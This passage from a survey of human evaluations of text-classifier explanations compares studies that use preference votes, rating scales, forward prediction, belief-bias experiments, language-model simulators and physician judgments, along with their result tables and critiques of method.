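A heatmap can do well on one of the narrower questions and badly on the other. Shading every word of the film review would make it complete, while shading only "superb" would make it correct. On Yelp, the Diversity LSTM's lead was much larger for correctness than for completeness, which fits the fall in attention to punctuation. Its main advantage there was leaving out unnecessary words. On SNLI, its lead was slightly larger for completeness. The winning share on the same Yelp reviews ranged from 65% to almost 90%, depending only on the question asked.

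Annotators in this study may have voted for a heatmap because they preferred the model's answer, a confound that any comparison of two models has to deal with. They saw the predictions of both LSTMs, and each model gets more than a fifth of the test items wrong on SNLI and QQP. The two models will have given different answers to some items, and the annotator then had to compare an explanation of a right answer with an explanation of a wrong one.

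Even if raters tended to side with the correct model, that is unlikely to have produced the overall result. The Diversity LSTM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary LSTM on Yelp, SNLI and QQP, so this tendency would have helped the ordinary LSTM a little. But it may well have changed the margins, and Mohankumar and colleagues do not report separate figures for the items on which the models agreed.

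Strout and colleagues avoided comparing explanations of different predictions by using only reviews that both models had classified correctly. This removed 34 of the 200 test reviews, so workers never judged an explanation of a wrong decision. A study could instead keep every item on which the models make the same prediction, right or wrong. Applying two extraction methods to a single classifier is simpler, because there is only one prediction to explain.

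### Scores for one rationale at a time

Chan and colleagues used ratings to test UNIREX, a way of training a classifier and a rationale extractor together. The training objective has three parts: the classifier's errors, the faithfulness of the rationales under word-deletion tests, and their resemblance to gold rationales. The user study compared two versions of UNIREX with two earlier methods, to which Chan and colleagues had added training on gold rationales:

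- UNIREX (DLM-FP) has a separate language model choose the words.
- UNIREX (AA-FP) takes the words with the highest integrated-gradients scores.
- SGT+P trains the classifier so that the words with the highest integrated-gradients scores are enough for its prediction.
- A2R+P selects words first and predicts the label from them.

Chan and colleagues asked five annotators to judge rationales for 50 random sentences from SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The researchers cut every rationale to the length of the sentence's gold rationale, so no method could gain by highlighting more. The annotators rated how well each rationale aligned with the predicted label. In a separate forward-prediction task, they guessed the predicted label and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

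| Rationale | Correct guesses | Confidence (1–4) | Alignment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 3.02 | – |
| Gold | 81.2% | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| UNIREX (DLM-FP) | 83.6% | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| SGT+P | 80.8% | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| UNIREX (AA-FP) | 72.0% | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41.2% | 2.83 | 2.97 |

DLM-FP came within 0.04 points of the gold rationales, which it had learned to imitate. A2R+P's rationales scored high on automatic comparisons with gold rationales, yet people gave them the lowest alignment ratings and guessed the prediction less often than chance. According to Chan and colleagues, A2R+P often predicted the wrong label while its rationale still resembled the gold rationale for the right one. For example, a classifier might call the film review negative and highlight "superb" and "moved me to tears". Those words would closely match the gold rationale, but people would say they don't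 fit the label "negative".

An automatic plausibility score can therefore rank a method high when people rank it last, because of the difference in wording described above. Overlap with a gold rationale measures whether the method marked what a person would have marked for the true label, while the alignment rating measures support for the label the model chose. People also felt more confident with A2R+P's rationales than with those of the other three methods, so their confidence did not indicate that their guesses were wrong.

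The smaller differences are less reliable. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.16 for the alignment ratings. Averaging 250 ratings per method removes some of this noise, but the same five people gave all the ratings. The gap between DLM-FP (3.96) and SGT+P (3.64) is not much larger than the spreads of 0.22 and 0.28 that Chan and colleagues report with these averages.

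In the table, people guessed a sentence's true label 92% of the time without highlights and 81% of the time with gold rationales. This drop remains unexplained. Chan and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that true and predicted labels differ, but guesses in both conditions were scored against the true label, so that difference can't explain the drop.

### Several scales, one order

Some studies ask for several ratings of the same explanation. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024) trained BERT to recognise counter speech (replies that oppose hateful messages) in YouTube comments. The classifier was right 73% of the time. They explained its decisions with LIME, integrated gradients and GlobEnc, which extends attention scores to account for other parts of each layer. They dropped ProtoTEx, which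 explains decisions by pointing to similar training examples, because the classifier it requires did barely better than chance.

Participants saw five comments with the true and predicted labels and rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on understandability, sufficiency, trustworthiness, satisfaction and helpfulness. On all five scales, LIME had the highest average (2.7 to 3.4), followed by integrated gradients (2.5 to 3.0) and GlobEnc (2.0 to 2.8). LIME's lead over GlobEnc was statistically significant on every scale. Its lead over integrated gradients was significant on four scales (p-values from 0.028 to 0.049) and narrowly missed significance on satisfaction (p = 0.052).

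The ratings on the five scales may agree because LIME was better in five separate respects, or because participants formed one general impression of each method and repeated it five times. The averages don't show which explanation is correct. If all five scales measure the same impression, together they are no stronger evidence than a single scale.

Böck and colleagues tested plausibility with forward prediction on five other comments rather than with a scale of its own. People's guesses were 2.9 percentage points more accurate with integrated gradients than with LIME or GlobEnc. That is a small margin for five comments, but the result does not confirm LIME's lead. Confidence averaged 3.5 for GlobEnc, 3.0 for LIME and 2.7 for integrated gradients, so people were most confident with GlobEnc, which they rated lowest on all five scales.

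The display may explain some of this. LIME led only in the rating task, where each method appeared in the graphic style its inventors designed, so participants rated the graphics along with the choice of words. In the forward-prediction task, all methods used the same green and violet shading.

LIME's first place also contrasts with the crowdsourcing experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which its top words helped people recognise film reviews no more than random words did. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Lu and colleagues hid every other word, so readers depended on LIME's selection. Böck and colleagues showed the whole comment and both labels, and a reader who already knows the answer can overlook a poor selection. They also had no random highlights for comparison and do not state how many people took part, so it is hard to say how reliable the ranking is.

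### Sensitivity and the absolute level

Ratings can't distinguish between explanations when nearly all of them get top marks. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) ran into this ceiling effect with two Llama models in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. The models answered multiple-choice questions and then justified their answers in their own words, so the study concerns free-text explanations, not extracted rationales. Admoni and colleagues trained the models to draw on the same words of the question for both the answer and the justification, then wanted to check that the justifications still read well.

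Three graduate students rated 80 justifications for plausibility on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the retrained ones, which means at least 88% of the ratings in each group were 3s. High ratings were likely because the instructions told the raters to ignore alternative answers, outside knowledge and the model's internal reasoning, which left them little to object to in a fluent paragraph.

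Admoni and colleagues intended only a sanity check, and the result has some value as one, since a serious loss of quality would have lowered the average. But the original models were only 0.08 points from the maximum, so even flawless justifications from the retrained models would have raised the average negligibly. Near-equal averages this close to the maximum are not evidence that two variants are equally plausible.

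A side-by-side choice can detect differences too small to show up on a rating scale. Suppose a rater finds one method's highlights slightly better on every text, but by less than a full point, and so gives both methods a 3 each time. The average ratings tie, but if the rater has to choose between the two, the better method wins every comparison.

Asking raters to choose between methods also keeps differences in their strictness from affecting the results. Suppose a strict rater gives method A a 3 and method B a 2, while a lenient rater gives them 5 and 4. Both prefer A. But if the strict rater had seen only A and the lenient rater only B, B would have had the higher average. Ratings can also avoid this problem if every rater judges every method and the analysis compares scores from the same rater, as in the tests that Böck and colleagues used.

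A choice between two explanations doesn't show how good people think either one is. Annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps in 99% of the bAbI comparisons, but they may have thought them excellent or merely less bad than the alternative. A large majority can also reflect a small difference, since everyone may agree on a slight advantage. Ratings are more informative about how good people think an explanation is. In the study of counter speech, participants rated LIME above both alternatives, but its averages were around the middle of a five-point scale, so they did not think highly of its explanations.

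Including gold or random rationales in the comparison gives a rough sense of how plausible the extracted rationales are, but it requires more judgments. Chan and colleagues had five rationales for each sentence, including the gold one. With 50 sentences and five annotators, this takes 1,250 ratings. Comparing every pair side by side would have taken 2,500 choices, because five rationales form ten pairs.

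Researchers can reduce the number of judgments by showing more than two explanations at once. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) did this for explanations of large language models. It presents a tool that lets users divide a text into groups of words. The tool then removes groups at random, measures how the model's answers change, and uses a version of SHAP to give each group a single score. For instance, a user who wants to know why a model advised against a restaurant can separate "signature and only dish" from the rest of its sentence.

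Ten people, six of them with machine learning experience, first used the tool to create explanations. Four experts then chose the most helpful explanation from each set of three, defined as the one that "best informed them of the model's decision logic and correctness". One explanation in each set used a person's grouping, and the other two came from the automatic methods MExGen and PartitionSHAP. MExGen starts with large units such as paragraphs and subdivides only the most important ones. PartitionSHAP is a faster variant of SHAP.

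The experts chose the human-made grouping 64% of the time, MExGen 28% and PartitionSHAP 8%. The human groupings did best (75%) on questions that require combining several facts, where the text has many separate clauses to isolate. The human groupings only tied with PartitionSHAP on faulty prompts that the experts had to understand.

Only four people made the choices, and the published percentages fit a total of 36, with 23 for the human groupings, 10 for MExGen and 3 for PartitionSHAP. Boyle and colleagues name the small sample as a limitation. The human-made explanations had another advantage, because their creators could look at the scores and regroup the words if the result seemed unsatisfying. Explanations revised until they make sense should appeal to other people. Boyle and colleagues had the tool display a faithfulness score, based on deleting and inserting words, partly to counter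 this kind of confirmation bias. But it is unclear from the experts' votes how much sensible word groups helped and how much revision did.

The question also combines two purposes, revealing the model's logic and helping people see whether the answer is correct. An explanation may do the first without the second, and an expert who preferred a different explanation for each still had only one vote.

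### Reasons behind a preference

A vote alone doesn't show why someone preferred an explanation. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) tried to work out the reasons afterwards. They studied language models' free-text reasoning on 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 from MT-Bench. In both collections, people had already compared pairs of responses and picked the better one.

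Li and colleagues scored the responses on twelve attributes, including faithfulness, completeness, conciseness and repetition. They defined plausibility as whether a response "sounds right" regardless of its truth, and correctness as whether all its steps and answers are objectively right. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo 32B) did most of the scoring, and three of the researchers scored a random sample. They then trained a statistical model to predict the human votes from the attribute scores, and used SHAP, which is also used to score words in a text, to measure how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

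The eight analyses covered four sets of scores for each of two collections, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. Correctness was among the five most influential attributes in all eight, and completeness in seven. Plausibility was in the top five in all four analyses of Chatbot Arena but only one of MT-Bench. Faithfulness was in the top five in only one analysis. Conciseness counted for a response in some analyses and against it in others. With Gemini's scores, it counted against a response in Chatbot Arena but for it in MT-Bench.

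These results suggest that people tend to choose the explanation that comes with the right answer, which matters for the comparison of the two LSTMs. When two models predict different labels, people may prefer one model's highlights largely because they agree with its prediction. However, the results come from mathematics and logic, where an answer is clearly right or wrong, and they may not carry over to highlighted words in a film review.

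A single vote can also hide weaknesses in the winner. When Li and colleagues ranked the models separately on each attribute, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-v1, all released by 2023, generally stayed in the top three. But Claude-v1 did poorly on repetition, and on MT-Bench the older GPT-3.5-Turbo beat GPT-4 on arithmetic and self-consistency. Li and colleagues therefore recommend rating separate attributes instead of collecting only wins and losses. Extra questions add information only if raters answer them separately, however, and the five matching scales in the counter speech study suggest that they may not.

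## Studies that ask people to predict the model

In forward prediction, people guess which label the classifier gave a text, usually with a rationale highlighted. Unlike a rating, a guess can be right or wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the task in 2017, reasoning that people who understand why a model makes its decisions should be able to predict them.

### Two answer keys

Forward prediction scores people's answers against the classifier's output, whereas tests of human sufficiency score them against the true labels. The output and the labels differ only where the classifier is wrong, so the two tests give nearly the same scores when the classifier is usually right. Suppose two people guess the classifier's output for 100 film reviews. Anna ignores the highlights and gives every review its true label, while Ben uses the highlights and predicts every output correctly, including the classifier's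 errors. Their answers differ only on the reviews the classifier gets wrong.

| | 95 right, 5 wrong: score against true labels | Score against output | 50 right, 50 wrong: score against true labels | Score against output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 95 | 100 | 50 |
| Ben | 95 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

When the classifier is accurate, Ben scores only 5 points higher with perfect highlights than someone who never looked at them. Any difference between two real extraction methods has to fit within those 5 points, so a study would need a great many judgments to detect it. If the sample has equal numbers of right and wrong classifier predictions, the gap is 50 points. Scoring guesses against the true labels, as Chan and colleagues did with UNIREX, favours Anna whatever the sample.

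### Human guesses and word-deletion tests

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Dong Nguyen (2018) made sure that the sample contained plenty of the classifier's errors. The classifier, a small feedforward network simpler than the CNNs and LSTMs in most of these studies, labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 83% accuracy and newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy. But it had misclassified 62 of the 162 reviews and 44 of the 144 posts used in the experiment.

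Workers on the platform CrowdFlower saw the whole text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the model's output. The instructions included cases in which the model was wrong, and workers had to pass a quiz first. Five workers judged each text, for $0.03 a judgment. Nguyen compared random words with three extraction methods: LIME, gradients, and word omission, which deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. Nguyen tested LIME with both 500 and 5,000 altered copies of each text.

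| Highlighted words | Film reviews: correct guesses | Newsgroup posts: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | .522 | .616 |
| LIME, 500 copies | .798 | .740 |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | .851 | .761 |
| Word omission | .868 | .744 |
| Gradient | .851 | .790 |

All three methods clearly beat random words, but their ranking differs between the two datasets. LIME improved with more copies, and a deletion test showed the same improvement. When words were deleted from a film review in LIME's order of importance, the network changed its label after 20% of the words were removed with 500 copies, but after only 7% with 5,000. This makes it more likely that default settings contributed to LIME's poor result in the crowdsourcing experiment by Lu and colleagues, although their classifier was BERT.

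The results on newsgroup posts show why the errors matter. With ten-word gradient highlights, workers guessed the network's output correctly 77% of the time, whether the network was right or wrong. With ten random words, they did so 66% of the time when the network was right and 51% when it was wrong. Random highlights looked passable on the correct predictions because workers could match the output by giving the true label. That strategy failed on the errors, so the advantage of gradient highlights grew from 11 points to 26.

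Film reviews did not follow this pattern. With ten random words highlighted, workers matched only 57% of the network's correct predictions, even though they could have read the whole review and worked out the true label. They probably judged from the highlights alone, which is understandable given that they were paid $0.03 for a review of several hundred words.

Nguyen also checked whether deletion tests could replace the workers, by correlating each text's share of correct guesses with the average fall in probability as its top ten words were deleted one by one. On film reviews, the correlations were about .15 where the network was right, and .29 and .37 for its two kinds of error. On newsgroup posts, they ranged from −.16 to .34. A deletion test can therefore roughly identify useless methods, but it is a poor predictor of which individual rationales people will understand.

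For example, the network confidently assigned one e-mail from the atheism newsgroup to Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "seminary" and "question", which were more common in the Christian newsgroup. Deleting a few of them changed the prediction, so the rationale did well on the automatic test. But workers saw that the e-mail was about atheism and guessed the network's prediction wrong. Although the highlights were faithful, nobody without access to the training data could have known that the network associated these words with Christianity.

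### Different winners for different purposes

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, asked whether one extraction method would be best for every use. They explained CNNs that classified Amazon reviews by sentiment and scientific abstracts by field (computer science, mathematics or physics). Half of the 100 texts in each test were ones the CNN had misclassified. Participants had three jobs:

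- **Choose the better model.** They saw a text with highlights from two CNNs that had given it the same label, and picked the more reasonable one. The CNNs' F1 scores were .90 and .81 on reviews, and .94 and .85 on abstracts.
- **Guess the prediction.** They saw only the top three words or phrases, without the text, and guessed the label. The CNN had been more than 90% confident, and a guess counted as correct if it matched the CNN's label, even a wrong one.
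- **Correct an uncertain prediction.** They saw the predicted label, the probabilities, and the top three pieces of evidence for and against, and guessed the true label. The CNN had been less than 70% confident.

A confident correct answer earned 1 point and a hesitant one 0.5. Wrong answers lost the same amounts.

| Method | Better model: reviews | Abstracts | Prediction: reviews | Abstracts | True label: reviews | Abstracts |
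|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | .02 | −.11 | .06 | .07 | .05 | .01 |
| Random phrases | .02 | −.12 | .12 | .29 | −.01 | .02 |
| LIME, words | −.02 | .03 | .69 | .70 | .02 | −.02 |
| LRP, words | .00 | −.03 | .13 | .26 | −.02 | −.06 |
| LRP, phrases | −.07 | .12 | .26 | .44 | .08 | .17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | .04 | .07 | .21 | .26 | −.03 | −.08 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | .06 | .06 | .23 | .38 | .05 | .02 |
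| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | .07 | −.03 | .65 | .53 | .05 | .06 |
| Decision trees, phrases | −.05 | −.13 | .64 | .51 | .10 | −.11 |

Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees were new methods designed for CNNs. Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to weigh the phrases that the CNN detects, and the other method trains simple trees to imitate the CNN's last layers.

LIME conveyed the CNN's predictions best. It scored .64 on misclassified texts in both datasets, so people who saw its three words usually guessed the CNN's wrong prediction. LRP's single words scored .26 on correctly classified reviews but −.01 on misclassified ones. However, LIME scored close to zero on the other two tasks.

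For uncertain predictions, LRP's phrases were the most consistent choice, partly because they did not always fit the prediction. In one case, the CNN leaned towards physics for a computer science abstract. LRP's supposed evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", from which the participant recognised the field as computer science. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME was less useful here because it found good evidence on both sides, which left people undecided.

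No method made people good at rejecting the CNN's incorrect predictions. When an uncertain prediction was wrong, every method, including random words, scored between −.25 and −.55 because participants tended to accept the label they had been shown.

Comparing two models was the hardest task. On reviews, no method did significantly better than random words, and agreement between workers was barely above chance (a Fleiss' kappa of about .05). People also tended to prefer whichever model had more text highlighted, which put the decision trees at a disadvantage because the tree for the better CNN often highlighted less.

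### Learning the model from examples

In these two studies, people saw the rationale for the prediction they had to guess. A highlight can then reveal the answer without teaching them anything about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020) separated the explained examples from the test examples in *Evaluating Explainable AI*.

Thirty-two students with some background in computer science or statistics took 39 tests in person. The texts were single sentences from film reviews, and the classifier was an LSTM that was right about 81% of the time. A separate set of tests used tables of personal data, with income as the label. The forward test had four steps:

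1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true label and the model's prediction.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new examples.
3. They returned to the original 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new examples again, without seeing explanations for them.

Each method's score was the change in people's accuracy between the two rounds of prediction. The model was right on half of the test examples, so someone who always gave the true label would be 50% accurate.

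Hase and Bansal added a counterfactual test, in which participants saw a text, the model's prediction and an explanation, and then predicted the output for an edited version of the text. One item replaced three words in "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". The model's prediction changed from positive to negative, but only 7 of 13 participants predicted this after reading explanations. LIME had given tiny weights to all five words in its explanation, so nothing there suggested that the edits would matter.

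Two of the five methods produce explanations like the rationales in the other studies. LIME shows five words with their weights, and Anchor looks for a few words that nearly guarantee the prediction. The other three methods show a similar training example (Prototype), a series of edits that flips the prediction (Decision Boundary), or a combination of all four (Composite).

People's accuracy on text, pooled across the two tests, was 62.7% without explanations. It rose by 1.0 point with LIME, 1.7 with Anchor, 3.7 with Prototype and 3.8 with Composite, and fell by 1.9 with Decision Boundary. The margins of error were about 9 to 13 points, so none of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and the study could have missed a useful effect.

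LIME helped by 11.3 points on the tables, and Prototype helped by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test when text and tables were combined. But Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons at a 5% significance threshold, so one would be expected to look significant by chance.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". On text, LIME had the highest average rating (4.78), although it had raised accuracy by only a point. Ratings did not predict success in the counterfactual test either. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The study therefore gives no reason to trust ratings as a measure of usefulness, but it does not prove them worthless, because they would be fairly informative if the upper figure were correct. Hase and Bansal make the same reservation.

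### Belief bias

Psychologists study belief bias with arguments such as "if all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly." The argument is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly. In forward prediction, a participant would make the corresponding mistake by giving the answer they believe is true, regardless of what the explanation suggests about the model.

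González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested whether this tendency can change which extraction method performs best. They used reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by marking a span in a Wikipedia passage. One version of BERT had learned the task properly. They trained another to mark the first place in the passage where the question's last word appears. For "When was the Latin version of the word Norman first recorded?", it would answer "recorded".

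Workers on Mechanical Turk had to mark the span that the model had chosen. Each of the 123 workers answered 35 items in a single condition, with either no highlights, highlights on the words that integrated gradients scored highest, or highlights on the words that plain gradients scored highest. After each answer, the interface showed the model's actual choice so that workers could learn how it behaved. Some passages contained a distractor, a sentence added to mislead the model but not a human reader.

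González and colleagues noticed that accuracy with highlights rose after about 15 items, so they treated the first 15 as training and based their main results on the remaining 20. The table shows how often workers matched the model, with and without the first 15.

| Model and passages | No highlights, last 20 items | Integrated gradients, last 20 | Plain gradients, last 20 | Integrated gradients, all 35 | Plain gradients, all 35 |
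|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, ordinary | .45 | .84 | .79 | .71 | .82 |
| Accurate, distractor | .38 | .52 | .49 | .46 | .57 |
| Odd rule, ordinary | .16 | .58 | .69 | .34 | .64 |
| Odd rule, distractor | .12 | .63 | .72 | .36 | .63 |

On the last 20 items, integrated gradients led with the accurate model (.84 against .79), and plain gradients led with the odd rule (.69 against .58). Most earlier studies had tested only an accurate model, which here would have favored integrated gradients. González and colleagues conclude that the usual design can lead to the wrong choice of method because workers can predict an accurate model's answers by answering the question themselves.

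However, the reversal depends on leaving out the first 15 items. Over all 35 items, plain gradients led in every row, including the accurate model on ordinary passages (.82 against .71). The averages imply that workers matched the accurate model on roughly 54% of the first 15 items with integrated gradients and 86% with plain gradients. Integrated gradients caught up only after workers had practice with feedback. Discarding a training period is reasonable, but the cut-off was chosen by looking at the same data, and it gave integrated gradients a lead of only .05. Plain gradients' advantage with the odd rule is better supported, since it appears with and without the early items.

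Belief bias also explains only part of how workers behaved without highlights. With the odd rule, workers gave the true answer on 48% of items and the model's answer on 16%, even though they had seen the model's answer each time, which fits the theory. But a worker who simply answered the questions should have been right far more than half the time, and with the accurate model workers also found the true answer on only 46% of items. Highlights from integrated gradients raised that figure to 88%, so much of their benefit may have come from showing workers where in the passage to look.

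### Choosing the better of two models

In a second experiment, González and colleagues showed 48 workers highlights from two models side by side and asked which model would perform better. Each worker judged 30 items. The pair always included the accurate model, along with either the model with the odd rule or a smaller version of BERT whose F1 score was about 20 points lower.

| Comparison | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
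|---|---|---|
| Accurate model and odd rule | .95 | .89 |
| Accurate model and smaller model | .52 | .85 |

When the models differed greatly, both methods worked, and the methods did not differ significantly. When the models were closer, workers who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance, while those who saw plain gradients chose correctly 85% of the time. This reversal does not depend on discarding any items, and it is much larger than the one in forward prediction.

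Workers' comments may explain the result. In the closer comparison, half of the comments on integrated gradients complained about irrelevant highlighted words, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues argue that workers could no longer rely on their beliefs and had to think analytically. But a worker who calls a highlight irrelevant is still applying a belief about which words ought to matter. Plain gradients may have won because they made the better model's highlights look more sensible, which would be a result about plausibility. González and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether integrated gradients were more faithful. Engineers might have found the odd-looking words informative.

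### The dispute over withheld explanations

González and colleagues criticise earlier forward-prediction studies for ignoring belief bias. They suspect that workers in the 2018 study relied exclusively on what they already believed. That study's results contradict this, because workers shown ten highlights chosen by word omission correctly guessed 81% of the network's errors on film reviews, and they could not have predicted any error by giving the true label.

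They criticize Hase and Bansal in more detail. They argue that withholding explanations during the test makes the task too hard, because nobody can learn how a model behaves from so few examples, and people who can't learn this fall back on their own beliefs. They also object that the test differs from the training and that the predictions without explanations always came first.

The balanced sample is the main defence against belief bias. Participants who always chose the true label would score 50% in the forward test, so the bias could lower their scores but could not make an explanation look helpful. A screening test checked that participants understood the balancing. Before seeing any explanation, they averaged 69.7% in the forward test, well above 50%. They may have learned from the examples shown without explanations, or misread the same ambiguous sentences that the model misclassified.

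Withholding explanations at the test was also justified, because the LIME display included the model's predicted output and would have given away the answer. In the counterfactual test, explanations stayed visible, so participants did not have to remember them, but LIME and Anchor did not produce a significant gain there either.

The objection about order is harder to answer. By the second round, participants had studied the same 16 examples twice and had already considered every test item once. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but practice could also raise scores, and tiredness could lower them. A group that repeated the procedure without explanations would have measured these effects. Some participants also said they had trouble remembering what they had learned, so a method may have failed the forward test because its explanations were uninformative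 or only because they were hard to memorise.

### Remedies and their costs

González and colleagues trained a weak model so that readers would have to set aside their own answer when predicting the model's. But nobody would deploy a model that always picks the last word of the question, and a method that exposes such a simple rule may not be the best at explaining the occasional errors of a good model. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a good model and selecting more of its real errors. However, participants who know that half the predictions are wrong may start guessing against their own judgment, which they would not do in normal use.

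Adversarial texts let a study use an accurate model and still include cases where it is wrong. With distractors, the accurate model's F1 score fell from .79 to .66, so it still answered many items correctly, and on those items workers could predict its answer by giving the true one. The model's answers also became harder to predict. With integrated gradients, workers matched the model on 52% of items, down from 84%, and the two methods were only .03 apart.

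In fictitious domains, people have no prior beliefs to rely on. González and colleagues cite experiments in which people predicted which recipes or medicines a system would recommend to aliens. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) similarly uses a task in which neither subject knowledge nor visual intuition helps, and hides the AI's classification during the test. Anyone who predicts better than chance must then have understood something about the decision rule. Such tasks are poorly suited to studying plausibility, though, because it depends on prior beliefs. Readers find "superb" a sensible reason for a positive label because they know what the word means, and they have no such expectations about aliens.

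Time pressure makes people rely more on what they already believe, and crowdworkers earn more per hour by rushing. González and colleagues paid $5.25 for about 20 minutes of work on 35 items, or about 34 seconds per item. They suggest pay schemes that reward accuracy, which would make each judgment more expensive. Extra time alone may not be enough, because a careful reader also becomes surer of the true answer, so the pay would have to reward matching the model's answer.

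### Language models in place of participants

Some recent studies have replaced the human predictors with language models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared extracted evidence with explanations that models write themselves. GPT-5-mini made the predictions, and DeepSeek-R1 repeated some of them as a check.

They explained three open-weight models from 2024 on 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini received the first question and the model's answer, with or without an explanation of that answer, then predicted the model's answer to the second question. MExGen, one of the methods that Boyle and colleagues compared, extracted the evidence, and a template turned it into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each explanation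 added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
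| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Whole sentences were far more useful than single words, and fluent rewording did not help. But according to the published prompts, GPT-5-mini never saw the passage, so a quoted sentence gave it new text that might contain the answer to the second question. For Llama, the top sentence added 16.9 points and a random sentence from the passage added 4.5, so the selection also mattered. A person who could see the whole passage would gain less from a quoted sentence.

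The reasoning also conveyed more about the passage than about the particular model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama and 18.2 on average when it predicted the other two models. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions instead, the gain from Llama's top sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, although step-by-step reasoning still ranked first. Hong and Roth leave open how closely these models' predictions match those of people.

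Hong and Roth (2026) did include people in an experiment earlier in the year, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw a yes/no question with a "robot's" answer and predicted its answer to a modified question, such as one about a sports car instead of a car. GPT-4's written explanations made both people's and language models' predictions more accurate. The study didn't test highlighted words, so it can't show whether people would prefer sentences to single words, as GPT-5-mini's results would suggest.

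Language models are also prone to something like belief bias. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked several models to predict a classifier's outputs, half of which were wrong. On several datasets, the models matched more than 70% of the outputs when given only the task and the label names. Adding explanations, including LIME's word scores, usually changed little. On IMDB film reviews, the models' answers almost always agreed with the true label, whatever the prompt contained, and telling the models to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the models could not simply solve the task themselves.

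## Studies with doctors, medical coders and lawyers as judges

Researchers who build classifiers for medicine and law often ask professionals to judge the rationales, because the judgments can require specialist training. Anyone who reads English can tell that "both leads are superb" supports a positive label, but it takes medical training to tell whether a remark about a leaking heart valve supports a diagnosis of systolic heart failure, and legal training to tell whether a string of adjourned hearings helps to show that a state denied someone a fair trial. Crowdworkers would still pick an answer if asked, and researchers might not be able to tell from the data that they were guessing.

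Professionals are expensive, so some of these studies rely on one or two of them. Lu and colleagues used five crowdworkers per text, so one unusually strict person couldn't decide the result, and the researchers could measure how much the workers agreed. A single expert's verdict reflects both the rationale and the expert's habits, and researchers can't separate the two. The same expert also has to judge every method's rationale for the same text and may remember one while judging the next. Shen and colleagues had enough workers to prevent this by forming ten groups.

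Experts disagree about which passages to select as rationales. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of how legal experts select them from human rights cases, considers several possible causes. Two experts may expect different outcomes from the same facts and choose different passages to support them. One of them may also already know the case and what the court thought of it.

### One physician and 100 diagnosis codes

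Hospitals label each patient's stay with codes for diagnoses and procedures, partly for billing. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, trained a CNN called CAML to predict these codes from the summary doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. There are almost 9,000 possible codes, and an average summary has about 1,500 words and 16 codes. CAML computes separate attention weights for every code, so it can highlight a different passage for each one.

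A physician judged explanations for 100 randomly chosen predicted codes. For each code, he saw the official description and one snippet from each of four methods, without the methods' names. Each snippet contained the four consecutive words that the method ranked highest, plus five words of context on either side. He selected every snippet that adequately explained the code, and could mark the best ones as "highly informative".

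CAML's snippets came from its attention weights. Two other classifiers, a CNN without attention and a logistic regression (a formula with one weight per word), supplied the words that contributed most to their scores for the code. The "code descriptions" method searched the summary for the four words most similar to the code's official description, without using a classifier.

| Source of the snippet | Marked "highly informative" | Marked "informative" |
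|---|---|---|
| Code descriptions (word matching) | 20 | 48 |
| CAML (attention) | 22 | 46 |
| Logistic regression | 18 | 41 |
| CNN without attention | 13 | 36 |

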